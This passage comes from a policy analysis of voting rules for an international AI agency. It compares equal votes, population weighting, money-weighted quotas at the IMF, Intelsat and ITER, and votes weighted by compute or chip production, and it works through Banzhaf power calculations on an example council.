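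Real elections do not fit the assumption of random voting. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, examined several kinds of American and European elections, including state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If people voted at random, percentage margins would be much narrower where there are more voters. The margins were only slightly narrower, because recessions, scandals and other events move many voters in the same direction at once. When Gelman and colleagues removed nationwide swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts among the states, the square-root pattern appeared almost exactly. They concluded that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls almost in proportion to the number of voters, so allocating votes in proportion to population is basically fair. By their estimate, the country with 100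 times as many voters should have about 63 times the voting power.

It would be hard to persuade the United States to accept either formula. China has about four times the population of the United States, so it would receive about twice as many votes under the square-root rule and four times as many under the proportional one. India would receive about as many votes as China, despite having far less compute than China or the United States. Penrose's argument also has little force for a government that does not answer to its voters, because it concerns the influence of individual citizens.

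## One vote for each state

Penrose wanted each country's votes to reflect its population, but most international organizations ignore population in their plenaries. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, and India, with 1.4 billion, each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. Negotiators of an AI treaty open to all UN members would probably start from the same rule.

### Equality in law and equality in votes

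Governments usually defend equal votes by appealing to sovereign equality. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organization on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", and the IAEA Statute uses nearly the same words. The principle means that states have the same legal standing, so none has a right to command another, and a treaty binds a large state as fully as a small one. It does not require them to have the same number of votes. The General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations lists territorial integrity and the freedom to choose a political system among the elements of sovereign equality, but not voting. Both the Charter and the IAEA Statute grant equal votes in a separate article.

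Equal voting and unanimity developed together at the diplomatic conferences of the nineteenth century. The League of Nations kept both rules for most decisions of its Assembly. In 1945 the UN's founders kept equal votes in the General Assembly but replaced unanimity with majority voting, so a single state could no longer block a decision there. They also gave five states a veto in the Security Council, even though the Charter calls all members equal. The IAEA Statute also departs from equality by reserving Board seats for states advanced in nuclear technology. An AI treaty could likewise affirm sovereign equality and still give the United States and China extra votes.

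### What large states get in exchange

Large states have accepted equal votes mainly in plenaries that can do little to them. The table compares three.

| Plenary | Decisions that need two-thirds of members voting | What it can ask of states | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Recommendations on peace and security, admission, suspension, expulsion, budget | Mostly recommendations | The Charter has no exit clause; Indonesia left in 1965 and returned in 1966 |
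| World Health Assembly | Treaties, amendments to the constitution, budget | Recommendations, treaties that bind only states that ratify them, and health regulations that a state can reject within a set time | The constitution has no exit clause; the United States left in January 2026 after a year's notice |
| IAEA General Conference | Budget, amendments to the statute, suspension | Recommendations to members and to the Board | By written notice |

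Other decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. The IAEA has about 180 members and a quorum of half of them, so as few as 46 votes could pass an ordinary resolution. The Conference can also decide by simple majority to require a two-thirds majority for additional types of question. The Board draws up the budget, and the Conference can only approve it or send it back with recommendations, which limits the Conference's control over money.

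Even a large majority in the World Health Assembly may commit states to very little. In May 2025 one of its committees approved a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, but the agreement will bind only the states that ratify it. Members of the World Trade Organization also have one vote each, but they may vote only if they fail to reach consensus, as South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains.

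The main exception is money, because the General Assembly can require members that voted against the budget to pay their share. Large states have resisted this. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its payments loses its vote in the Assembly, and by 1964 the Soviet Union was that far behind. The Assembly avoided formal votes for nearly all of that year's session so that it would not have to enforce the rule, and in 1965 it gave up on enforcing it. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut the American share of the budget from 25% to 20% unless the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. The UN kept equal votes, but the next year members agreed to seek consensus in committee on the outline of the budget.

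The Soviet Union and the United States could easily have afforded the sums in these disputes. An AI power could lose much more by obeying an order to halt a training run, so the long survival of equal votes in the General Assembly is weak evidence that they would work for such orders.

### Small majorities and large blocs

If all 193 UN members vote, 97 votes make a simple majority and 129 make two-thirds. The table shows estimates of the smallest shares of population and funding that could produce these majorities, based on 2024 UN population figures and recent scales for dividing the UN's regular budget. The last two columns refer to different groups of states, because some populous countries pay very little.

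| Majority | Votes | Least populous states' share of world population | Smallest contributors' share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | About 3.5% | About 0.5% |
| Two-thirds | 129 | About 9% | About 2% |

The United States and China together pay about 42% of that budget. However, the 97 least populous states include Israel, Qatar, Norway and Nicaragua, which have little reason to vote as a group.

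The Group of 77 is a more realistic majority. Developing countries founded it in 1964 to negotiate together on trade and development. It now lists 134 members, including China, which calls itself a supporter rather than a member, and Palestine, which has no vote in the General Assembly. The other 132 are still enough for a two-thirds majority. The members usually agree on a position and let one state speak for the group, so other governments have to bargain with the group before a text reaches a vote. These countries and China together have about 80% of the world's people, but without China they pay only about a tenth of the UN's regular budget.

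In 1974 developing states used their majority to pass the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which asserted each state's right to nationalize foreign property. The vote was 120 to 6. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it and did not accept it as law. Developing states could also easily win a vote on AI that had little effect on the states that opposed it.

It isn't clear that the Group of 77 would vote together on AI. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are members, but they also joined the American declaration on AI supply chains and would have more to lose from compute limits than most other members. A designer should still test how a draft would work if the group did vote together. To block a measure that needed two-thirds of a 193-member plenary, the two AI powers would need 63 other states to vote with them.

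### How states have voted on AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led one on safe and trustworthy systems in March 2024, and in July China led another on helping countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly created an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, again without a vote. A July 2025 draft of the text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to non-military AI.

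Agreement broke down over the panel's membership. On February 12, 2026, the Assembly voted to approve the 40 experts over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. China voted in favor, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. The 117 supporters were 98% of those voting yes or no but only 61% of the membership, so the proposal would have failed under a rule that required two-thirds of all members.

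The result shows that an AI power can lose badly under equal votes. It is a weaker guide to how states would vote on binding limits, because the panel only assesses evidence. The United States could vote no without having to stop anything afterward, and the other members could outvote it without giving up much.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Meanwhile, China has founded its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined soon afterward. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and three of them (Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa) also signed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration.

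Any state can join. The founding agreement provides for a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, and the Council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry reports how the Council votes. If every member had a seat and an equal vote, China would have one vote in 37 despite having most of the members' compute, but if the Council decided by consensus, China could block any decision.

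Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans with 14 other AI bodies and agreements a month before the signing. They gave each one point for each of five features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored one out of five, and they noted that the plans did not yet define who would pay or who would decide. The signing has since put more of these features in place.

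Guey and colleagues also found that bodies open to any state put more emphasis on sovereignty and development, while those that admitted only states with shared values concentrated on rights and safety. The sample is small and they chose prominent cases, but the pattern matters for an agency with equal votes. WAICO's first priority is to help members build AI capacity. A majority of the world's states might want the same from an AI agency and have little interest in restraining the AI powers. Their votes could then turn a body meant to control risk into one that mainly spreads the technology.

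### Would equal votes suit an AI agency?

The strongest reason to give every state an equal vote is that dangerous AI systems could harm people in countries that build none, for example through a cyberattack or an engineered disease that spreads across borders. But *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI. UN Secretary-General Guterres raised the same concern at a conference in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). However, a seat does not require an equal vote, since a state whose vote counted for less could still speak, propose amendments and see the evidence.

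Equal votes may also improve compliance. A developer under strict limits could move a training run to a country with looser rules, so the agency would need the cooperation of states that have little compute today. Their governments would find it easier to defend a limit at home if they had an equal vote in setting it. This is plausible, but the pandemic agreement and similar texts can't show whether it is true, because states can decline to ratify them. Equal votes also avoid the need to measure compute or renegotiate voting weights when a country's share changes.

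The main objection is that the states voting for a limit might bear almost none of the burden. On the example council, A and B have 90% of the compute but only two of the 12 votes. With a threshold of seven, seven smaller members with a combined 7% of the compute can impose a compute limit on A and B. A two-thirds threshold requires eight votes, and the smaller members can still act alone even with a threshold of ten. A threshold of 11 would guarantee that at least one AI power consented, and a threshold of 12 would guarantee that both did. Either threshold would give every other member the same power to block.

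Posner and Sykes's objection to ordinary voting applies here too. Suppose that under a proposed limit, A loses 15, B loses 3, and each of the ten smaller members gains 1. The limit passes by ten votes to two, but the members as a group lose 8. If the limit prevents a serious danger and each smaller member gains 2 instead, the group gains 2. The vote is ten to two in both cases, so the count alone doesn't show whether the group gains from the limit.

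A and B can avoid both outcomes by not joining. Without A, the agency would cover a quarter of the world's compute, and without either, it would cover a tenth. The United States, which has the most compute, already rejects global governance of AI, so it would probably not join an agency whose plenary had equal votes and the power to halt training runs. Drafters could keep equal votes for decisions that place little burden on outvoted states, such as electing council members or recommending test standards. For binding limits, they could require a second majority among the states most affected, as the International Seabed Authority does for some decisions, or give those states more votes.

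## Votes weighted by money: the IMF, the World Bank, Intelsat and ITER

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, give more votes to members that contribute more money. They have done so since states agreed to create them in 1944, and the United States has been the largest shareholder in both throughout. They are obvious models for a drafter who wants the AI powers to join an agency, and their history offers evidence on who controls a body with weighted votes and how hard the weights are to change.

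### How an IMF member gets its votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it must provide, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. These make up all but about 30 of Nauru's 1,480 votes, but less than 0.2% of the roughly 831,000 held by the United States.

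Each IMF member originally had 250 basic votes. That number stayed fixed as quotas grew, so basic votes fell from about 11% of all votes in the 1940s to about 2% by 2008. That year members agreed on an amendment that sets basic votes at 5.502% of the total and divides them equally (the Australian Parliament published the text). An AI treaty that promised small states a minimum share of votes would also need to set that minimum as a percentage of the total.

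A formula, also from 2008, guides the size of quotas. The IMF works out each member's share of the world total on four measures and combines them:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

For this formula, the IMF blends GDP at market exchange rates (60%) with GDP adjusted for local prices (40%), averaged over three years. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from abroad, and variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. Reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent narrows the gaps between members, so a country with a combined score 100 times another's gets a calculated share about 79 times as large.

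Governments then negotiate the actual quotas, which can differ widely from these results. China's calculated share, for example, is about twice its quota share. Petróczy cites Clark (2017), who found that military alliances also influenced how the IMF and the World Bank distributed votes between 1951 and 2010.

### A veto that no text grants

The United States has 16.49% of the IMF's votes, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08%, Germany 5.31%, and France and Britain 4.03% each. The 27 members of the European Union together have about 25.5%, but they vote as separate states. The table combines these shares with examples from the IMF's list of special majorities.

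| Votes needed | Examples | Who could block |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes cast | Loans and most everyday business | The United States, the EU states, Japan and Britain together |
| 70% of all votes | Interest rate on SDRs, suspending a member's voting rights | The United States, Japan, Germany and France together |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating new SDRs, expelling a member, amending the treaty | The United States alone |

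If the United States votes no, the other members have at most 83.51% of the votes, short of the 85% required. Any member with more than 15% would have the same veto. Smaller members can block only by combining their votes. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium have just enough together, with 15.42%, but China, India, Russia and Brazil have only 13.52%. The other members cannot expel the United States, but they have more than the 70% needed to suspend its voting rights if it breaks its obligations.

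Members have adjusted the threshold to preserve this veto. The original treaty, printed in the US government's Statutes at Large, required only 80% of the votes to change quotas, when the United States had about 30%. Members later raised the threshold to 85%, so the United States could keep its veto even if its share fell below 20%.

### How power changes with the threshold

Petróczy asked whether a different threshold would bring members' voting power closer to their share of the votes. She calculated members' Banzhaf indices at every threshold from 50% to 87% and measured the gap between power and votes in several ways, including one that gives a small state's relative loss the same weight as a large state's. The table gives some of her results as shares of the members' combined power.

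| Measure | United States | Japan | China | India | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% | 0.09% |
| Share of power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% | 0.09% |
| Share of power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 0.15% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has a disproportionately high Banzhaf score, as one large member among many small ones typically does. At 85%, few combinations of members can pass a proposal, and those that can would rarely still pass it without one of the large members, so the largest members all have the same score. These equal scores do not show the difference that matters most to a government reading a draft, which is that the United States can block a proposal alone, while Japan would need allies with almost another 9% of the votes.

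Members' shares of power came closest to their shares of votes at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure. At 58%, the United States had 16.93% of the power, and no member's share of power differed from its share of votes by more than about 3%. Petróczy presents the threshold as something designers can adjust when the weights are too hard to renegotiate. At the IMF, though, a threshold of 58% would end the American veto, and the United States could veto the amendment to introduce it, which would need 85% of the votes. Matching power to votes also carries over any unfairness in the weights, so if China has too few votes, it would have too little power as well.

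### Directors who vote for other countries

The IMF's council, the Executive Board, meets several times a week and has 25 directors. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain each have their own director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, and most other members share one with a group of countries. A shared director casts all the group's votes as a single bloc. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists one group that included Belgium, with 65,571 votes, and Armenia, with 2,752. Armenia's votes counted in favor of any decision the director supported, even if Armenia opposed it. Leech and Leech (2006), cited by Petróczy, criticized this system for giving too much influence to small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. If several small states shared a seat on an AI council, the treaty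 could reduce the problem by letting their director split the group's votes.

Forethought notes that directors rarely vote formally and try to reach consensus. They know the voting weights, so they can see which side would win and usually settle before a vote. This makes it hard to separate the effect of votes from other sources of influence. Loans need only a simple majority, which the United States can neither reach nor block alone. Yet in 2025 the IMF lent Argentina $20 billion at Washington's urging, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. GZERO Media also reports that members felt pressure to avoid discussing climate change after the Trump administration objected to the IMF's work on it. The United States could offer Argentina its own money and threaten to reduce its support for the IMF, so its influence would probably exceed its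 16.49% of the votes under any voting rule.

### Shares that fall behind the economy

The treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, but a review need not change them. In December 2010 members agreed to double total quotas and shift shares toward emerging economies. The package included a treaty amendment, which needed acceptance by three-fifths of members with 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the reform took effect the next month. By then 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). The other members together could not have reached 85% without the United States.

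The delay did very little to protect American voting power, because the reform would lower the American share only from 16.73% to 16.48% and leave the veto intact, according to a table from the IMF (2010). Meanwhile, China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. Votes there depend mostly on members' capital shares. China has about a quarter of the votes and can therefore block major decisions, which need 75%. Britain and the Netherlands joined, but the United States did not.

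Members were supposed to finish the next review by January 2014 but closed it in 2020 with no change in quotas. The first Trump administration had signaled during the negotiations that it wanted no change, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019). In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase for every member, which leaves relative shares unchanged. The IMF (2023) reported that governors with 92.86% of the votes supported the increase, a total that required the American vote.

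Congress has held up this increase too. It takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas consent, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ* reported 72.78% in October 2025. The United States has 17.42% of quotas, so the others cannot reach 85% without it. In May 2026 the Executive Board extended the deadline to November 15. In October Treasury Secretary Bessent was still seeking congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The US government can therefore vote for a change that Congress then delays for years. An AI treaty would face the same risk if new voting weights needed national approval.

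China had 6.09% of IMF votes in April 2017 and has 6.08% now, although its share of world output at market exchange rates rose from about 9% in 2010 to about 17% in 2025. The next review, due by 2028, will be the first real opportunity since 2010 to change shares, according to the Atlantic Council's *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024), which also describes American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role. Members have agreed to work on a new formula, but their April 2026 principles call for avoiding "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review (IMF, 2026).

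This record largely supports the view that voting weights outlast the facts that justified them, although the weights do change. The American share has fallen by almost half since the 1940s, and the 2010 reform brought India and Brazil into the ten largest members, alongside China and Russia. But revision has been slow, and it has not reduced the American share enough to end the United States' veto.

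Votes in the World Bank also mostly follow members' shares of its capital. The United States has 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, according to the World Bank's *United States*. Amendments there need 85%, so the United States can block them alone. Capital increases need only 75%, according to Forethought, so it would need other members' support to block one. In the arm that helps the poorest countries, the United States has 9.56% of the votes and amendments need 80%, so it has no veto. Forethought quotes the criticism that the largest shareholders, especially the United States, have more influence in the Bank than their current costs justify.

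### Intelsat: a leader that gave up control

Western governments created Intelsat in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Its starting position was closer to that of AI today, because one country, the United States, had a commanding lead in a new technology and could have built the system by itself. The United States wanted the political benefits of an international organization and gave up some control to get them. The details of Intelsat's voting rules in this section come from Forethought's rough note, which relies on secondary accounts.

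Under Intelsat's temporary agreements, which lasted until 1973, votes depended on expected telephone traffic. The United States began with about 61%, Western European states had about 30%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had about 8.5% between them. New members could take no more than 17% in total, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not drop below half. If decisions had required only a simple majority, the United States could have made them all alone.

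Members therefore agreed on a stricter rule for 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, rates, contracts and satellite launches. They first sought unanimity. If that failed, a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then proceed with the support of only Canada, Japan and Australia. A united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them, while the United States could veto any of the 14 kinds.

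The same rule would treat the two AI powers very differently. If the members of the example council paid for an agency in proportion to their compute, and their votes matched their payments, A would have 75% of the votes, B 15% and the other ten members 10% together. A would need another 12.5% to pass a decision, which it couldn't reach without B, but after 60 days it could act with nine of the smaller members instead. B's veto would therefore last only two months, while A's would be permanent. China would have little reason to accept B's position. A requirement that weakens with time could still suit decisions where both powers fear a long deadlock.

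The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, reduced American control. Votes on the council were weighted by each member's use of the system, but the United States could hold no more than 40%. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the weighted votes. A 40% share would still have been enough to block them, so the agreements also let a decision pass if all but three council members supported it. The United States could then block a proposal only if at least three other members also withheld support.

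The American share of the vote in Intelsat fell as traffic grew elsewhere, to about a quarter by the mid-1980s. Unlike IMF quotas, Intelsat's weights changed without a new political bargain each time, because members had agreed in advance to recalculate them. The first set of rules was also temporary, so other countries had a set time to renegotiate once they had more experience with satellites. Intelsat is the main exception to the IMF's record, and it suggests that weights become outdated mainly when the states that would lose votes must approve every change. Agreeing in advance to recalculate the weights was easier in a body that sold a service, since members could measure use from its accounts and those that used it more also invested more.

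### ITER: weights behind a wall of vetoes

ITER, an organization building an experimental fusion reactor in France, is one of the few technology projects that include the United States, China and Russia. The other members are the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Votes are weighted by contribution. According to Forethought, Europe's share is 45.6% and each other member's is 9.1%.

If ITER decided everything by a simple majority of these votes, Europe would dominate it. Europe could win with any one partner and would lose only if all six others united against it. If members voted independently, Europe's vote would decide the outcome in 62 of the 64 ways the others could vote (97%), and each other member's vote would do so in two of 64 (3%). Europe would therefore have about 31 times as much power as each other member, with five times as many votes.

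ITER's members require unanimity for the budget, the choice of director-general, changes in cost-sharing, new members, amendments and several other matters, including the adoption of the weighted voting system itself. Europe pays nearly half the cost but has no more formal power on these questions than India or South Korea. Weighted voting applies only to the remaining decisions. ITER shows that the United States and China can both join a body with weighted votes, but they did so on terms that let either one block any major decision.

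ITER's members have agreed on budgets and continued construction under a unanimity rule. The project is many years behind its original schedule, but technical faults and the division of manufacturing among seven members contributed to the delays, so they are weak evidence against the rule. ITER also imposes fewer demands on its members than an AI regulator would. Disputes can slow the reactor, but all the members want to finish it, and none has to stop its own fusion research.

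### Does money suit a regulator?

Like development banks, organizations that manage trade in a commodity such as coffee have often used weighted voting. According to Forethought's summary of work by Stephen Zamora (1980), it suited commodity organizations because their tasks were narrow and members could easily agree to weight votes by exports or imports. Zamora also found that agencies with weighted votes operated with an unusually high degree of consensus, partly because their work did not threaten individual members. An AI agency that ordered companies to stop work would threaten some members directly.

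At a lender, members' votes also match what they put at risk. If the IMF makes a bad loan, the members that provided most of the money stand to lose most. Payments to a regulator only cover its running costs, so a state may bear a loss unrelated to its share of the budget, for example if its developer loses months of work or an uncontrolled system attacks its citizens. Votes based on payments would also be cheap to buy. In an agency with an annual budget of $500 million, a state could get 10% of the votes by providing $50 million, far less than the cost of one large data center.

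However, the line between the two kinds of body is not sharp. The IMF attaches conditions to its loans that can reshape a borrower's economic policy. Commodity organizations have restricted exports, which is a form of regulation, and EU governments pass laws by a voting rule that takes population into account. Weighted votes can therefore work for regulation when the weights reflect who has a stake in the rules, but these cases do not support weighting votes by money in an AI regulator.

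Weighting votes by money has the clear advantage of appealing to the largest payer. The Trump administration has withdrawn from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, and GZERO Media attributes the decision to stay partly to the control that American votes provide. If an AI agency based votes on the UN's scale of payments, the United States would have about 22% and China about 20%. If decisions required 85% of the vote, either country could block any decision alone, including an order against its own developers. At 70%, neither could block a decision alone, but together they could. At a simple majority, even their combined 42% would not be enough to block one.

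For decisions on the budget and any jointly owned computing center, weighting votes by contribution and requiring about 70% to pass would protect the main payers without letting either AI power block funding alone. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, counts states as well as contributions in its votes. Under either arrangement, votes on inspections or orders to halt work would not reflect the burden on each state, so a drafter who wants to weight those votes needs a measure more closely tied to AI.

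## Votes weighted by compute, chip production or AI investment

An AI agency could weight votes by how much compute a state has, how many AI chips it makes or how much it invests in AI. All three measures are more closely tied to AI than budget contributions are, but each would give control to different states. No organization has weighted votes by any of them. The nearest precedent is an agency that weights votes by oil consumption.

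### Votes for using oil

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, 16 industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency to share oil and reduce demand during shortages. Their treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program (1974), gave each founder three general votes and divided another 100 by oil consumption. The United States received 48 of those 100, so it had 51 of the 148 combined votes, or about a third. Japan had 18 combined votes and Luxembourg had three.

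A majority needs 60% of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast. The United States could not block such a decision alone, because the other founders had 97 votes and needed only 89, nor could it pass one without support from about half the members. The treaty uses this majority mainly to manage the program and apply obligations that members have already accepted. New obligations require unanimity, so the largest oil consumers gained influence over how the agency carried out existing obligations but could not impose new ones.

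The International Energy Agency's board must review the weights every year, but it can change them only by unanimous vote. A country whose share of oil consumption has fallen can therefore veto a cut to its own votes, which makes these weights even harder to revise than the IMF's.

### How much compute each country has

The research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips using customs records and estimates of domestic production, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, which relays Epoch AI's figures. Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the United States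 to have 80% of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). India has 1.6%, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news site ABP Live.

An earlier estimate, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025), gave the United States roughly 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China 15%. The website *US vs China* notes that the Epoch AI dataset of this kind covers only about 10–20% of the world total. The difference between this 15% and the later estimate of 10% may therefore be due to the method as much as to any Chinese decline.

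Counting by owner instead of location gives China an even smaller share. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included rented capacity and estimated that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

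Under compute-weighted voting, these differences would determine when China could block a decision alone.

| What analysts counted | United States | China | China could block alone at a threshold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | 85% |
| Chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, by location | 72% | About 10% | 90% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | 95% |
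| Chips that a country's developers can use, including rented ones | No estimate | About 12.5% | 87.5% |

The unit used also affects each country's share of the votes. China received 18% of AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. An agency could instead count electrical capacity, which inspectors can check more easily than chips. The United States had 67% of AI data center capacity by that measure in 2024, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). However, a megawatt of old chips would then earn as many votes as a megawatt of new ones. Experts who count computing power also have to choose which kind to count. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while peak computing power grew only 2.6 times.

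### Who owns, rents or hides the chips

A treaty could give the votes for a data center to the state where it stands, the state where its owner has its headquarters or the state whose companies use it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish a company's home territory from the territory where it operates, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. If an American company builds a data center in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirati government can cut off its electricity, but the US government can give the company orders and restrict its supply of chips.

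Votes for compute are best assigned to the state that hosts the chips, because inspectors can visit the site and count them. Ownership can change without any chips moving, since owners can create subsidiaries or sell equipment to each other. Location and ownership currently give the United States almost the same share, so the choice would barely affect its votes. It would matter more if American companies put many more of their chips in the Gulf. Drafters could then split the votes, so that a site with 2% of world compute gave one percentage point each to the host state and the owner's home state.

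Rented capacity should also count for the host, and the state whose companies rent it should get nothing. This rule has a drawback, because a compute limit constrains the developer that uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But nobody has reliable figures on use. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit), or between 3% and 45% of the world total. Cloud providers do not publish the figure. If votes followed use, a customer could also rent extra capacity just before the agency counted them.

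Smuggling makes customs records a less reliable measure of a country's chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because information is scarce. Regulators could ask for chips that report their location. Tavenner (2026) discusses this method in *Should We Track AI Chips?* with a researcher who has studied it for export controls. A chip's location would still not show who was using it or for what.

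Governments are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into all their military clusters. The simplest rule is that compute earns no votes until inspectors have verified it, though any compute limits would still apply to hidden chips. A state would then lose some influence by keeping a cluster secret, but the United States would lose little. If it had 72% of world compute and hid chips amounting to 10% of the world total, it would still have 62 of the remaining 90 percentage points. That would give it 69% of the votes, which is more than two-thirds.

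Weighting votes by compute would also let one member limit another's votes, even if each member's compute could be verified. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Under compute weights, tighter controls would also slow the growth of China's voting share, so China would have good reason to demand limits on those controls before joining the agency.

### Compute weights on the example council

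Suppose each member of the example council has votes equal to its share of compute, so A has 75, B has 15 and each of the other ten has one. The last three columns of the table give each member's Banzhaf measure.

| Threshold | Who has to agree | Patterns that pass | A | B | Each smaller member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | A | 2,048 (50%) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | A, plus B or five others | 1,662 (40.6%) | 81.2% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
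| 85% | A, plus B or all ten others | 1,025 (25.0%) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.05% |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | A and B | 1,024 (25%) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 95% | A, B and five others | 638 (15.6%) | 31.2% | 31.2% | 6.2% |

A has a veto at every threshold. At two-thirds it can also pass any proposal alone, which would make the council's votes a formality. B gets a veto only above 85%. From there up to 90%, A and B can pass any proposal together, and the smaller members have no power even though they hold 10% of the votes and ten of the 12 seats. Raising the threshold to 95% gives the smaller members power, but then any six of them can block a proposal that both A and B support.

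Real shares would produce similar results, but small errors in measurement could change who controls a vote. At a 75% threshold, the United States could decide alone if the agency credited it with 78% of compute, its share of recent supply. If the agency instead used its share of all supply since 2022, which is 72%, the United States would need another three percentage points from other members. The two AI powers would together hold 82% by that measure, so at an 85% threshold they would need support from other members.

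### Votes for making chips

Weighting votes by chip production would favor the states that could enforce a compute limit by withholding supplies. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) names TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). South Korean companies also make most of the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other machines and specialized chemicals.

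Suppose a treaty gave a third of the votes for making AI chips, a third for memory and a third for chipmaking machines. Taiwan would receive nearly all of the first third and South Korea most of the second. The Netherlands and Japan would share the last third with the United States and hold a large part of it. China would get few votes. If the formula also counted chip design, the American share would be much larger, because Nvidia and most other leading designers are American.

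A broader definition would produce a very different ranking. The Asset's *AI rewires trade* reports an estimate that China has the largest share of trade in all AI-related goods, at 18%, compared with 12% for Taiwan, 6% for South Korea and 3% for Japan. Governments would therefore argue over which products to count, as they argued over the IMF's quota formula.

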